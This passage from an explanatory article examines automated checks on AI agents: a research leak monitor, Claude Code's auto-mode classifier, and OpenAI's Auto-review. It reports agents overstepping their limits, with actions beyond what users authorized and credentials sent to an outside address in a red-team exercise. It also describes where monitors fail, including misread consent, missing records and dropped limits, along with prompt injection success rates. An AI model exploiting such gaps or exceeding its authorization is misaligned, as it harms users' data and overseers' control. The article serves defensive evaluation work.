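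The researchers then removed parts of the monitor to see which mattered. Without the links between files, it detected 48 of the 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. Without its memory of earlier steps, it detected 16. When it no longer compared actions with the user's restriction, it detected 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. General alerts about sensitive data therefore seem to work less well than checks against what the particular user has forbidden.

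These results depend on a complete record of what the agent did. When parts of the record were missing, the monitor detected only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7 percent. Gaps are likely because an office agent often works across services from several companies, and not all of them will report what happened to a file. The attacks also had limited variety, since the 120 violations were variants of 24 templates.

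Hossain and colleagues propose sending the unknown cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. The reviewer would then get far fewer prompts, each with a specific reason to look closely.

### A second model that judges each action

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model checks most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, and allows or blocks each one. Anthropic described the mode in an article on 25 March 2026.

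The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because the agent might use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results because planted instructions arrive in them. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent if they seem to contain an attack.

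The decision has two stages. In the first, the classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the same information again, this time reasoning through the case. Anthropic measured both versions itself:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary actions blocked** (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| **Synthetic exfiltration attempts missed** (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |
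| **Real overreaching actions missed** (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |

Both the ordinary actions and the overreaching ones came from Anthropic employees' own sessions. In the overreaching actions, the agent went beyond what the user had authorized, with no attacker involved. There were only 52 of these, so the 95 percent interval for the 17 percent figure runs from about 9 to 30 percent.

Adding the second stage lets more harmful actions through, but it makes the check usable by reducing mistaken blocks. In the earlier example with one leak per 10,000 requests, about one in 1,850 refusals by human reviewers stopped a leak. At the rates in the table, about one in 870 blocks would stop a leak with the first stage alone, and about one in 43 with both stages. A mistaken block also disrupts the agent's work less than a mistaken refusal by a person, because the agent gets the reason and usually finds another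 way to continue.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier might treat the request as permission to overwrite the change's history on the shared server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

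This weakness matters in the invoice example. The classifier would see the phrase "summary totals only" and the call that created report.csv. It would have enough information to block the email if that call showed the agent copying rows, but it couldn't tell rows from totals if the call only named a file that another tool had produced. The user also asked the agent to send the auditor something, and the classifier tends to misread this kind of partial consent.

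According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier now blocks messages containing sensitive details that the user didn't authorize for that recipient. It also treats limits stated in the conversation as reasons to block until the user lifts them. However, the program doesn't store these limits as rules, so a limit can be lost if the program shortens a long conversation to save space and drops the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold, but a rule against using the email tool is too broad for the invoice task.

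OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex combines a second model with a sandbox. The reviewing model judges only actions that would cross the sandbox's limits. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions mentioned earlier, it received 720 and approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 99.3 percent of synthetic prompt injection cases involving stolen secrets, uploads to outsiders or running an attacker's code. It refused 90.3 percent of overreaching actions. It also approved 99.1 percent of real requests that users had approved. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and the researchers warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security.

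### Why the rules depend on data and destination

OpenAI and Anthropic describe the leaks they want to block in similar terms. OpenAI lists sending private data, secrets or credentials to untrusted destinations. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge an action's real effect, whatever the command looks like. Sending a password file to an unknown server is a leak regardless of how the agent phrased the command or what reason a document gave for it. The check doesn't have to determine whether the agent was tricked or made an honest mistake.

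A rule needs to account for both the data and its destination, since data that is harmless in one place can be a leak in another. By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts only the project folder and the code repositories already connected to it, but a company can list other places it trusts. Anthropic also distinguishes types of data. For example, a private repository is an acceptable place for confidential company material, but privacy alone doesn't make it acceptable for passwords or personal data.

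Users can override many of the classifier's rules by asking for the exact action. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the repo's history, but a direct request to overwrite it does. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve an action that falls under the built-in rule against exfiltration, even at the user's request. A user who wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

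Anthropic's results suggest why a rule that ignores consent makes sense. If the classifier's most common mistake is to see consent where there was none, such a rule removes that mistake, which matters because a leak can't be undone. The user's own message may also be unsafe. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an Anthropic employee a request that looked like ordinary teamwork, and the employee passed it to Claude Code. In 24 of 25 repeat runs, the agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic's engineers concluded that checks based on the user's intent had nothing to detect, because the user had made the request, and that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the leak.

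The strict rule will sometimes block legitimate work, such as sending files to a new contractor whose server isn't on the company's list. It also helps only when the classifier identifies an action as exfiltration. In the invoice example, the classifier would first have to determine whether the user had authorized sending the rows to the auditor. It could wrongly conclude that the user had, and then the rule wouldn't apply.

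### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week test that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then retested it with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

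On those new attacks, the classifier caught about half of what it had previously missed but missed about 2 percent of what it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The 7 percent includes attacks that Anthropic had already seen, so the result on the unseen ones is better evidence. Anthropic notes that Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, so the rate doesn't apply to everyday use.

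Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex in July 2026. The testers tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model in each setting. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as data theft or fraud.

| | Attacks that succeeded without the automated check | With it |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5** | 0.09% on average | None |
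| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude result reveals little about the classifier. If the 0.09 percent covers the same three models, only two of 2,160 attempts succeeded even without auto mode, so the models had already resisted nearly all of them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the automated check made a much larger difference, cutting the success rate by about 69 percent. That is well below the 99.3 percent that OpenAI measured for Auto-review, although the tests used different attacks and probably different versions.

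Zero successes in 720 attempts is also limited evidence, because the attempts covered only 72 scenarios. If repeated attempts at one scenario tend to end the same way, the test amounts to 72 observations, and the true success rate on new scenarios could be as high as about 4 percent. The testers used their own browser tools for both products, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, though, which if anything should have made them more effective against Claude.

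Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem, and evidence soon appeared that it hadn't. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that on 26 August 2026, the security researcher Rehberger published attacks on auto mode that worked in three or four out of five runs. Anthropic responded that the classifier was a best-effort protection and that isolation and network limits were the real boundary. A few runs of a skilled researcher's attacks show that the rate of data loss isn't zero, but they can't show how high it would be for ordinary users.

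Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and those who choose auto mode may do different work. The auto mode share would also look lower if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode.

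### Should a classifier replace the reviewer?

The best argument for the classifier is that it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the paid testers blocked 13.6 percent. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly. But he points out that 11 percent still got through, and he would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

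For careful reviewers, the main drawback of switching to a classifier is that it makes mistakes about what the user consented to, because it has to infer what the user meant by "summary totals only", which the user already knows.

A classifier may also repeat the same error across many users. Suppose that 1,000 people's agents propose the same harmful action. If each person had the testers' 13.6 percent chance of refusing, about 136 would refuse, and one of them might report it. A classifier that misjudged the action once would probably misjudge it for most of the 1,000, and none of them would have seen a prompt. Leaks could then be rarer overall but happen in larger groups. Reviewers can share errors too, because a prompt that shows only a file name misleads everyone who reads it. But a vendor can correct a classifier for all its users at once, as Anthropic did after Apollo's test, and it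 can't do that with human reviewers.

It is also harder to say who is responsible for a leak. With an approval prompt, an identifiable person agreed to the action, even if it would be unfair to blame them for facts the prompt left out. In auto mode, the vendor writes the basic rules, the employer may list trusted destinations, and the user may add exceptions. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user's exception can override some of the employer's rules inside the classifier. An employer who wants a firm limit has to set a deny rule that takes effect before the classifier. If the classifier allowed the invoice email, neither the user nor the employer would have decided to send the rows, and vendors already tell users that these checks don't guarantee safety.

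### From an option to the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the next week, for new sessions on individual and Team plans, and that it would email the administrators of larger organizations before changing their default.

The October change extends automated review from programming to general office work, but the data Anthropic published to support auto mode came only from Claude Code. An office agent's outbound actions are more often emails and shared documents than shell commands. As with the auditor, whether such an action is a leak tends to depend on who is allowed to know what, and a classifier tested on code may be worse at judging that. Anthropic also used its findings to strengthen auto mode in the other apps, but its announcement gives no error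 rates for them.

Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. They can do this in auto mode with an ask rule, which always brings up a prompt for the actions it covers. A company could write an ask rule that covers all emails to outsiders and leave routine work to the classifier. Its reviewers would then get fewer prompts but would still be asked to approve sending report.csv.

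When Claude Code asks about a shell command in manual mode, the prompt may now include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and hands most later decisions in that session to the classifier. Anthropic leaves this option off prompts triggered by an ask rule, because those would still appear in auto mode.
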